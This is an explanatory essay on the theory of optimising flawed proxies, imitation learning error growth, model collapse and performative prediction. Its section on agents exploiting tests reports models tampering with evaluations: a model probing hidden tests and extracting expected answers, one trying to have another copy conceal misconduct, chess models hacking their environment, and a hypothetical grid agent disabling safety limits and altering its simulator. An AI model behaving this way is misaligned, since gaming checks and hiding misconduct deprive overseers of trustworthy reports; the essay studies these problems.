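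Marklund and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† between the two. If the designer sets V† equal to V₀, a catastrophe means the agent does worse than a policy chosen in ignorance.

Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. Let p be the largest such average for any outcome, which is the attainability of the easiest outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

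I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [ V† log₂(V†/b) + (1−V†) log₂((1−V†)/(1−b)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability b. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable.

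### The proof in a toy problem

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Each outcome is safe with a small probability b, independently of the others. Each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and most policies lead to safe outcomes, so an uninformed choice of policy does fairly well. But an agent that maximises an unrelated reward in effect picks an attainable outcome at random, which is safe only with probability b.

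Suppose each outcome is attainable in one environment out of a million. This is equivalent to dividing all outcomes at random into a million groups and drawing one group of attainable outcomes. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group.

The designer fixes the proxy before the draw, so its top choice has to be safe often enough on average across all million groups. Raising the probability of a safe choice in one group from b to V† takes at least as many bits as the KL divergence between coins with those two probabilities. Rewards are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the bits add up. Concentrating on some groups doesn't save bits either. With b = 0.01 and V† = 0.5, treating all groups equally takes at least 2.3 bits per group. The designer could get the same average by guaranteeing a safe choice in just under half the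 groups and leaving the rest to chance, but that takes about 3.3 bits per group, averaged over all groups.

### The bound in numbers

With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline b of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the KL divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

A million times this is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photographs. These values therefore do not make a safe proxy impossible to specify.

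Obtaining the bits may be harder than storing them. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit about the true reward, provided the designer picks the pair without using that reward. The designer would therefore need at least 2.3 million choices. At ten seconds each, these would take about three years of full-time work. A company could afford that, and existing text about what people value could also supply some of the information.

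The table shows how the bound changes, with the threshold still at 0.5.

| Baseline b | Attainability p | Bits per group | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 | 0.3 megabytes |
| one in a million | one in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | one in a million | 165 | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 2.3 | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 2.3 | 0.3 terabytes |
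| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.3 | 290 petabytes |

The bound is proportional to 1/p but depends only logarithmically on the baseline, so the baseline has little effect. If p is one in a billion, the designer would need more than 3,000 years of full-time work to supply the bits through pairwise choices. If p is 10⁻¹⁸, even storing the bits would be a serious problem.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem's bound does not depend on the length of an outcome's description. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 7 bits, however long its full description is. For the bound to require a terabyte per contingency at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

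A baseline that small is conceivable if an outcome is safe only when trillions of details are all correct. The details would also have to be unrelated, since otherwise a short rule could cover many of them.

### What the assumptions contribute

If rewards were literally independent, no number of judgements would help a reward model predict the next one, yet real reward models predict new judgements much better than chance. Marklund and colleagues address this in a second theorem, which divides outcomes into cells. The reward is the same throughout each cell and independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the cell that is easiest to attain.

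They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same environments. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable together or not at all, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of them. But suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of a million, independently of the rest. At least one of them is then attainable in 63% of environments, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4.

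The task determines which assumption is closer to the truth. "The customer receives a correct refund" covers a huge number of possible logs, and a competent agent could produce one of them in almost any environment. If the true reward depends only on such broad descriptions, the bound is tiny. It is large only if small differences between outcomes matter and the agent can't count on reaching any particular acceptable outcome.

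The bound also depends heavily on the proxy being fixed in advance. In the toy problem, a designer who could wait until the environment was known would face only one group of outcomes. The designer could then ask whether each of 69 attainable outcomes was safe and have a 50% chance of finding a safe one, without needing millions of bits. Marklund and colleagues propose continual learning of preferences as a possible remedy, which requires the designer to judge an outcome correctly before it becomes irreversible.

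A hypothetical agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid illustrates why a proxy is hard to correct in advance. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but could not forbid every other failure of the same kind.

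The catastrophic outcome of optimising a flawed proxy depends on the assumption that the agent knows the environment completely. Suppose an uninformed policy earns a true reward of 0.9, and a fully informed agent with a nearly useless proxy earns 0.01. If the agent carries out its plan only 10% of the time, and otherwise has the same effect as an uninformed policy, its expected true reward is still 0.81. It falls below 0.5 only when the plan succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

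### Why limited capability can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker optimiser can benefit from a poor proxy. Their agent starts from the uninformed policies that tie for best in expectation. It maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a random choice among those policies, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation. By their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law, for any positive information budget, however small, some proxy within that budget and some value of λ let the agent earn more than V₀. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out to be better than others.

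In the running example, maximising this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by e^(λ × mark), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For small λ, the true return rises at a rate equal to the covariance between the marks and the true rewards under the reference policy. This covariance is positive because most answers get the right mark. The true return rises from 5.58 at λ = 0 to about 7.5 at λ = 0.55. As λ increases further, the bluff's mark of 10 outweighs its rarity, and the true return falls to 4.2 at λ = 2 and 1.0 at λ = 3.

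Theorem 3 does not give the size of the gain or a way to find λ. It also limits capability only by restricting how far the policy may move, not what the agent knows or could do. A very capable model under a strong penalty satisfies the theorem's conditions, but only while the penalty applies.

### Agents that exploit their tests

Some models already act to alter the measurement. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish between exploiting surface features such as length, fabricating the reasoning behind an answer, manipulating the judge that gives the score, and tampering with the tests or logs. They argue that exploitation progresses from surface features towards tampering as models become more capable. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite an experiment in which reasoning models had to beat a chess program.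 When legal play seemed hopeless, the models often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

An evaluation by the nonprofit research group METR shows how much such behaviour can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code detailing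 the expected answer.

Counting these attempts as failures gives an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. This may understate the model's capabilities, because it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, but includes work the model did not do. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours that is so wide because several of the long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

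This is one model on one set of tasks, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The result is consistent with capability making exploitation more common, but it does not show that capability is the cause. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

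The figures also cover only the cheating that METR detected. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI found and reported such behaviour, but says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

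An agent that edits its tests does not necessarily care about its score. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The essay argues that it is not true by definition that reinforcement learning produces such agents. Its argument concerns policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

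In those methods, the reward determines how strongly each update makes an action more or less likely. The policy does not have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. Suppose training on the grader's marks has made the writer bluff. The writer may have learned to predict which answers the grader marks highly, or it may have picked up a habit of sounding confident. Both policies produce the same answers during training. To tell them apart, the engineers could replace the grader with one that penalises bluffs and tell the writer about the change, without training it further. The writer would then stop bluffing if it was pursuing marks, but not if it was bluffing out of habit.

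Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on learned optimisation considered the further possibility that training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that this goal differs from the reward used in training. Such a model could plan capably without pursuing the proxy.

The case against expecting reward-seeking is weaker for language models than for agents trained from scratch. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so further training could reinforce reasoning about the score. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. But this does not show what the model was pursuing, since a model that aims to finish a task may also reason about how its work will be checked.

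Maier and colleagues give a more general reason for doubting that a trained model maximises its objective. They divide its shortfall from the best possible function into three parts, none of which can be negative:

- The *approximation error* arises because the model class may not contain the best function.
- The *estimation error* arises because the training data are finite.
- The *optimisation error* arises because training stops short of the best model in the class.

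All three are positive in practice, so the trained model almost certainly does not satisfy its objective exactly.

That conclusion is sound but modest, because a shortfall can be greater than zero and still negligible. Maier and colleagues also argue that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, because they can't know in advance when more of it will start to do harm. They treat the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default for general-purpose systems, mainly because the proxy's errors may have heavy tails. Not knowing the tails is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the worst case is the likely one. The outcome also depends on more than the tails, as the examples with dependent errors showed.

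The objection about reward-seeking matters for some of the mathematical results and not for others.

| Result | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|
| Hackability, from Skalse and colleagues | Nothing, since it concerns only which policies exist |
| Huang and colleagues' lower bound on regret | Any algorithm that lacks further information about the true reward |
| Upper bound on regret from the coverage coefficient | A policy whose average mark is at least that of the comparison policy |
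| Results on light and heavy tails | Selection of candidates with high proxy scores |
| Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues | A policy that maximises the proxy in the environment where it acts |
| Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues | A policy that maximises the proxy minus a penalty |

A writer that bluffs out of habit harms customers as much as one that pursues marks, and the regret bounds apply equally to both. But Theorem 1 concerns what an agent does with its knowledge of a new environment. If the company moves the file of marks, a habit of editing the old file becomes harmless, whereas an agent that pursues marks will look for the file's new location.

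The proof for the toy problem also covers agents that don't maximise the proxy exactly, such as one that always picks the attainable outcome with the tenth-highest proxy reward, because that choice still contains no information about safety beyond what the proxy supplies. But the agent must compare outcomes by their proxy rewards. A system that follows fixed habits without working out where they lead may do as well as an uninformed policy, which is usually safe in the toy problem.

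Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective while in use. It might still act as though it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave open the conditions under which it is safe.

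## Models trained on loss that run on their own outputs

Engineers can avoid a proxy reward by training a model to imitate people. Training then only minimises a loss on recorded examples, as in the classical problem. But the classical guarantee assumes a fixed distribution, so it fails if a model's outputs become part of later inputs. This can happen within a single task, where each action affects the next situation, or across models, where one model's outputs become training data for its successor.

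### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose the company records how an experienced employee handles customers' cases. Each case takes T steps, such as looking up an account, asking a question or issuing a refund. Engineers train the writer to predict the employee's next action from the case so far, which is called *behaviour cloning*. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on regret grows with the square of T.

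To derive the bound, assume that the employee always takes the same action in the same situation, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator would choose a different action from the employee, averaged over the T steps of the employee's cases. Until its first mistake, the imitator meets only situations that the employee would also have reached. By the union bound, the probability of a mistake somewhere in the case is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the imitator may be in a situation that the employee never met, and the recordings say nothing about what it will do there. In the worst case it costs 1 more than the employee at every step, or T in total. Hence

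expected extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10, but a test on the employee's own cases would show only 0.1 mistakes per case.

An imitator reaches this bound if it makes a mistake at the first step with probability 0.1, never recovers from it, and otherwise acts perfectly. Its error rate over the 100 steps is 0.001, and its expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, the extra cost is at most about 5, because later mistakes affect fewer steps.

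The same problem can arise when a model predicts a sequence of symbols. Suppose the correct output is the same symbol, 0 or 1, at every step, and a model copies its previous output but flips it by mistake once in 1,000 steps. After a flip, every symbol is wrong until the next flip. On average, 4.7 symbols in a sequence of 100 are wrong, according to a formula by Kääriäinen quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

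### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which gives the learner examples of how to recover. Engineers train a policy on the expert's cases. They then let that policy act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add these answers to the data, and train again on all the data. After several rounds, they keep the policy that does best on validation data.

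The benefit depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles every later step. Now start with the expert in charge of the whole case, and let the learner take over the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extra step given to the learner adds at most u times the probability that the learner chooses differently from the expert there. Adding these up gives

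expected extra cost ≤ uTε,

where ε is now the error rate on situations that the learner itself reaches. With the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.1 × u. If the expert can put a mistake right within a few steps, u is small. If the mistake is irreversible, such as deleting a customer's records, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

The comparison between 10 and 0.1 × u makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because the two error rates are measured on different situations. The situations the learner reaches are more varied, so the same model may have a higher error rate on them. DAgger's guarantee also adds a constant that does not depend on ε, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to u × T. DAgger needs an expert available to label new situations, so recordings alone are not enough. In tests on a racing game and a Mario game, it still performed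 better than earlier methods.

### When log loss removes the penalty for length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth without new labels. The imitator has to minimise the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. Language models usually train on this loss too. The total log loss over a case depends on the probability the imitator gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions.

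The older analysis bounds the average error per step, then multiplies by T to bound the probability of a mistake anywhere in the case. Foster and colleagues bound that second probability directly. Suppose there are n recorded cases, the class Π contains |Π| policies, and the total reward for a case lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

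8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps does not appear in this formula. With 10,000 cases, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014 × R. If each case either succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the bound is 1.4 percentage points, whether a case takes 100 steps or 1,000. If the reward for each step can be up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with the number of steps. This is consistent with the quadratic T²ε bound, which applies when only the average error per step is known.

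The result assumes that the policy class Π contains the expert's policy and that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. To remove the penalty for length, the policy must also use the same parameters at every step. If it has separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| grows with T and the penalty returns.

A transformer, the usual kind of network for language models, meets the last condition because it uses the same parameters at every position in a text. The other two are doubtful for human writing. People continue the same text in different ways, so they are not a deterministic expert. Foster and colleagues prove that for experts that are not deterministic, when each step can earn up to 1, the number of recorded cases needed may grow with the square of T, even for algorithms that can question the expert. It is also unknown whether a class of networks contains the process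 that produces human text. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where it does not. They prove that for any objective in the style of next-token prediction, the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best model in the class can grow at least in proportion to sequence length. In principle the data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but doing so may take too much computation.

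Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, so that the class contained the expert. The shortfall did not grow with the number of steps in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which had to become more complex to handle longer sequences.

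They also prove that when the policy shares parameters across steps and the class contains the expert, no algorithm that queries the expert improves on training with log loss for every class. Querying the expert can still help greatly in particular cases. If the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step, DAgger can learn the correction from a few episodes, while an imitator with only recordings must learn the complicated rule.

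### Training on text that earlier models wrote

Errors can also build up from one model to the next, because language models write much new text and developers may train later models on it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, found that such training can make rare outputs disappear and reduce variety, an effect known as *model collapse*.

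Random sampling alone can make models trained on earlier models' outputs lose rare kinds of answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is in a regional dialect, and each new model trains on 1,000 answers from the previous one. In the simplest case, the new model produces each kind of answer as often as it appeared in the sample. The chance that the sample contains no dialect answer is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the new model never writes in the dialect, and neither does any later model trained only on its outputs. The chance that the dialect has disappeared is about 84% after ten rounds and 91% after twenty.

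The dialect's expected frequency stays at one in 1,000, because in a few runs it becomes more common by chance. Variety among common answers lasts much longer. The probability that two randomly chosen answers are of different kinds falls by a thousandth of its value per round on average, so it would take about 690 rounds to halve.

Real language models generalise from their examples and can produce outputs that were not in the sample, so an output lost in one round may return in a later one. But some common practices make rare outputs less likely in every round. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) mentions tail truncation, which removes the least likely outputs, and changes in temperature, a setting that controls how often a model makes unlikely choices. It also cites evidence that these feedback loops disproportionately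 harm the representation of minority groups.

Adding new real data each round can bring back answers that sampling has lost. If people wrote 100 of the 1,000 answers in each sample, a dialect answer would appear among those 100 about once every ten rounds.

Keeping old data helps in a different way, by giving each new batch less influence than the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied training pools that retain everything from earlier rounds, which is closer to practice, as Hardt notes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). If a pool starts with 1,000 human answers and grows by 1,000 generated answers per round, the first generated batch makes up half of the pool when it is added, the second a third and the third a quarter. The variance that a batch adds to an answer's frequency is proportional to the square of the batch's share. These squares, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and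 so on, sum to less than 0.65, so the total added variance is at most 0.65 times that of a single sample of 1,000. If each batch replaced the previous one, every round would at first add roughly the full variance of a sample. The original human answers also stay in the pool, so a dialect answer among them never disappears from the data.

This explains much of the dispute about how serious model collapse is. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* reports that in several studies accumulating real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. *Screening Collapse* concludes that training on model outputs does not by itself determine the result. The result also depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the size of the samples.

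### How quickly real data corrects a model

Hardt analyses the same loop at the population level, meaning that each model trains on unlimited data and minimises its loss exactly. A model trained in this way on log loss reproduces the distribution of its training text. Let P* be the distribution of real text, P₀ that of the first model and λ the share of generated text in each round. If the generated text always comes from the latest model, then after t rounds

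P_t − P* = λ^t × (P₀ − P*).

With 10% real data, λ is 0.9, so each round leaves 90% of the previous deviation. After 20 rounds, 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the initial deviation remains. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 30% of replies to some question and the first model uses it in 10%. After 20 rounds, the 20-point gap shrinks to about 2.4 points, and the model uses the phrase in about 27.6% of replies.

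The deviation still shrinks to zero if the share of real data falls from round to round, provided that the shares sum to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1/21 of the deviation remains after 20 rounds, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the deviation never falls below half its original size.

Keeping all the old generated data reduces random drift but makes this correction much slower. Suppose the initial pool follows the first model's distribution, each round adds as much data as that pool contained, and 10% of the new data is real. Then 77% of the initial deviation remains after 20 rounds, and reducing it to 12% would take about two billion rounds.

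Hardt's analysis leaves out the finite samples that caused the loss of the dialect. Under its formula, the dialect would keep its frequency of one in 1,000 forever, even when all the training text is generated. With 10% real data and samples of 1,000, the expected frequency also stays at one in 1,000, but random errors from earlier rounds carry over into later ones. In the long run, the variance of the frequency is about 5.3 times what one round of sampling would cause. The real data prevents permanent loss, but about 67% of the training samples contain no dialect answer, compared with 37% for entirely real samples of the same size. With samples of a million, the frequency would typically vary by only about 7% of its value.

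*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also separates a round's own sampling error from the effect of earlier errors on its data. In its synthetic study with strong feedback, confidence regions had to allow for both, even after repeated retraining. More data would not remove every error that Hardt's analysis omits, either. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by gradually removing noise. It shows that truncating this process is enough to make successive models drift away from the real distribution, even with fresh real data in every round.

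### When people choose which outputs to keep

Generated text and images often reach later training sets because somebody liked them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the model and people's preferences change together. In each round, users see several outputs and choose one, and they are more likely to choose an output that matches their preferences. The next model trains on the chosen outputs, possibly mixed with real data. The users' preferences then move a little towards what the new model typically produces.

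Small advantages compound in this loop. Each output has a reward between −1 and 1 that measures how well it matches the users' preferences, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to e^(τ × reward). With τ = 5, many outputs to choose from and fixed preferences, if one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 1.65 per round, or about 22,000 over 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues prove that without real data, if one output starts with a large enough advantage, the model eventually produces only that output, and the preferences converge on it too. With enough real data, the model and the preferences approach the same end state from any starting point.

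Experiments with image generators and simulated users tested this. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became the dominant class. With either initial preference, all ten classes of image stayed close to equal shares when 90% of the training data in each round was real.

These experiments are weak evidence about changing preferences. In the main runs, the preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round, so after 20 rounds they still depended mostly on where they had started. Almost fixed preferences could have produced much the same takeover. The theorem does not explain the stable runs. At τ = 5, it requires the generated share of the data to be below about one in ten billion, but the share in these runs was 10%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge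 that the constants in their condition are worst-case values.

They also tested whether choosing the real data carefully could keep each of four particular classes at 8% or more of the output. With equal amounts of real data from every class, a 50% share of real data failed for all four, while an 80% share succeeded. A mixture weighted towards costly classes succeeded with only 33% real data, and its data cost about a third less than in the 80% case.

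Filters can have a similar effect to users' choices. Developers often try to prevent collapse by selecting the generated data that most closely resembles real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make variety disappear faster when the real data are incomplete, for example when hospitals cannot pool their patients' records. The filter then removes cases that are rare or absent locally but important overall.

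Users' choices and filters select among outputs, much as a proxy reward does. Behaviour cloning and retraining on unselected outputs involve no such selection. Errors accumulate in both, but neither favours outputs because a grader overrates them. If each model reproduces the frequencies in a random sample of its predecessor's answers, the flawed answer that occurred once in 10,000 answers keeps the same expected frequency, and the chance that it eventually takes over is one in 10,000. An optimiser rewarded for that answer makes the model certain to give it. A lower average error also protects an imitator, but not a policy under strong optimisation. Cutting the error rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers the T²ε bound for 100 steps from 10 to 0.1, whereas making the flawed answer a hundred times rarer left the worst policy just as bad.

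## Prediction when the deployed model changes the data

A model that generates no training text can still change the data it later learns from, because people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts a high risk of default for an applicant. The bank charges that applicant a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

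Economists discussed this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that invalidated it. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to it. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both between 0 and 1, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

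### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues asked the same question about models that learn from data. Their *distribution map* gives the distribution D(θ) that follows the deployment of each model θ, so the performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ loss(θ, z) ], where z comes from D(θ).

The bank doesn't know the map in advance and can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ. In the basic framework, a model produces the same distribution whenever the bank deploys it, regardless of which models it deployed before.

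Suppose the bank lends to everyone in a group of similar applicants and makes a single forecast θ of their chance of default. The interest rate rises with the forecast, and the chance of default is

p = 0.3 + 0.5θ.

The outcome y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and the loss of a forecast θ is (y − θ)². If the chance of default is p, the expected loss is (θ − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the error of the forecast, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is correct. Here the forecast changes the chance of default to p = 0.3 + 0.5θ, so the performative risk is 0.3 − 0.1θ.

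A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. After the bank deploys θ, the actual chance of default is 0.3 + 0.5θ, and forecasting that chance gives the lowest expected loss on the resulting data. The chance equals θ only when θ is 0.6, so 0.6 is the only stable forecast. It is correct once deployed, and its expected loss is 0.24.

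A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. Here the risk, 0.3 − 0.1θ, falls as θ rises, so the optimal forecast is 1. The bank then predicts certain default and charges the highest rate, and 80% of the borrowers default. The forecast is too high, but its loss is only 0.20.

If the bank retrained after deploying the forecast of 1, it would switch to 0.8, which has a loss of 0.16 on the data it already has. But deploying 0.8 would lower the chance of default to 0.7, and the loss on the new data would be 0.22, which is a higher performative risk than that of the forecast of 1.

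The bank can check whether a model is stable using data collected after its deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the bank cannot tell from those data that another model would have had a lower loss once deployed. Optimality is harder to check because it requires comparing the model with every other model, each on the data its own deployment would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

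### When repeated retraining converges

Organisations usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the idealised version that Perdomo and colleagues analyse, the bank finds the model with the lowest expected loss on the data observed after the last deployment, deploys it, and repeats. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 0.30, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, with each round halving the distance to 0.6.

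Their convergence theorem uses three constants:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly the data respond. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The theorem measures the distance between distributions by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes when the example changes by one unit.
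- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which that slope rises when θ increases by one unit. A large γ means that the loss curves steeply upwards on both sides of its minimum.

In the bank's case, raising the forecast by d changes a fraction 0.5d of the outcomes from 0 to 1, so ε is 0.5. The slope of the loss is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2.

The theorem states that if εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θ_S, and after k rounds of retraining from θ₀

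|θ_k − θ_S| ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × |θ₀ − θ_S|.

Here εβ/γ is 0.5, which is exactly the rate at which the bank's forecasts approach 0.6.

The proof compares the results of deploying two models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining finds on D(θ). On D(φ), the expected loss is lowest at G(φ), so its slope there is zero. On D(θ), the slope at the same point can differ from zero by at most β times the distance between the two distributions, which is at most βε × |θ − φ|. By strong convexity, that slope is also at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to the minimum on D(θ), which is G(θ). Hence

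|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εβ/γ) × |θ − φ|.

Each round of retraining therefore brings any two models closer together by at least this factor. The distance between successive models shrinks at least as fast, so the sequence converges to a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Only one such model can exist, because retraining would bring two of them closer together, which is impossible if it leaves both unchanged.

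### When retraining keeps going

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions fails. For example, suppose drivers respond to a congestion forecast θ by avoiding the road, so that the chance of congestion becomes 1 − θ. A forecast of 0.5 would be stable, but retraining from a forecast of 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In this example, εβ/γ is exactly 1.

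Even when feedback is weak, retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not strongly convex. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ, where ε > 0. After a positive θ the outcome is positive, so the loss is lowest at −1. After a negative θ it is lowest at 1. Retraining therefore jumps between −1 and 1, however small ε is. In ordinary supervised learning, strong convexity only makes training faster.

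The theorem also assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for finite samples, in which retraining brings the model close to the stable one and keeps it there. This version allows feedback only half as strong, and the number of examples needed per round grows exponentially with the number of variables in each example.

A cut-off can break the sensitivity condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can cause a large change in the outcome.

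In an extreme case, an event happens if the forecast is at most 0.5 and doesn't happen if the forecast is higher. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Even when stable models exist, finding one under strong feedback belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They call a mixture stable if no single model has a lower average loss than the mixture on the pooled data the mixture produces. In the extreme case, the learner could choose with equal probability between a forecast of 0.5 and one just above it. The event then happens half the time, the average loss is just over 0.25, and no fixed forecast has a loss below 0.25 on the same data.

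Their theorem concerns online algorithms, which update a model after each new example. If, over many rounds, an algorithm's average loss comes arbitrarily close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, then a random choice among the models it deployed is close to stable. This is because the comparison in hindsight and the definition of stability both measure loss on the data that the deployed models produced. Random sampling adds only an error that averages out.

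This result requires no assumption about how people respond, but it does require an algorithm with the hindsight property. Gradient descent has this property for convex losses, but the training losses of deep neural networks are generally not convex in their parameters. Stability also does not make the forecasts informative. In the extreme case, each forecast alone determines whether the event happens, yet every forecast in the stable mixture is about 50%.

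*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way to find stable mixtures with few deployments. Deploying a model often costs far more than collecting extra data.

### How far a stable model can be from the optimum

If the loss changes by at most L when an example changes by one unit, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model and every optimal model are within

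2Lε/γ

of each other. For the bank L is 1, so the limit is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5. The actual distance, from 0.6 to 1, is 0.4.

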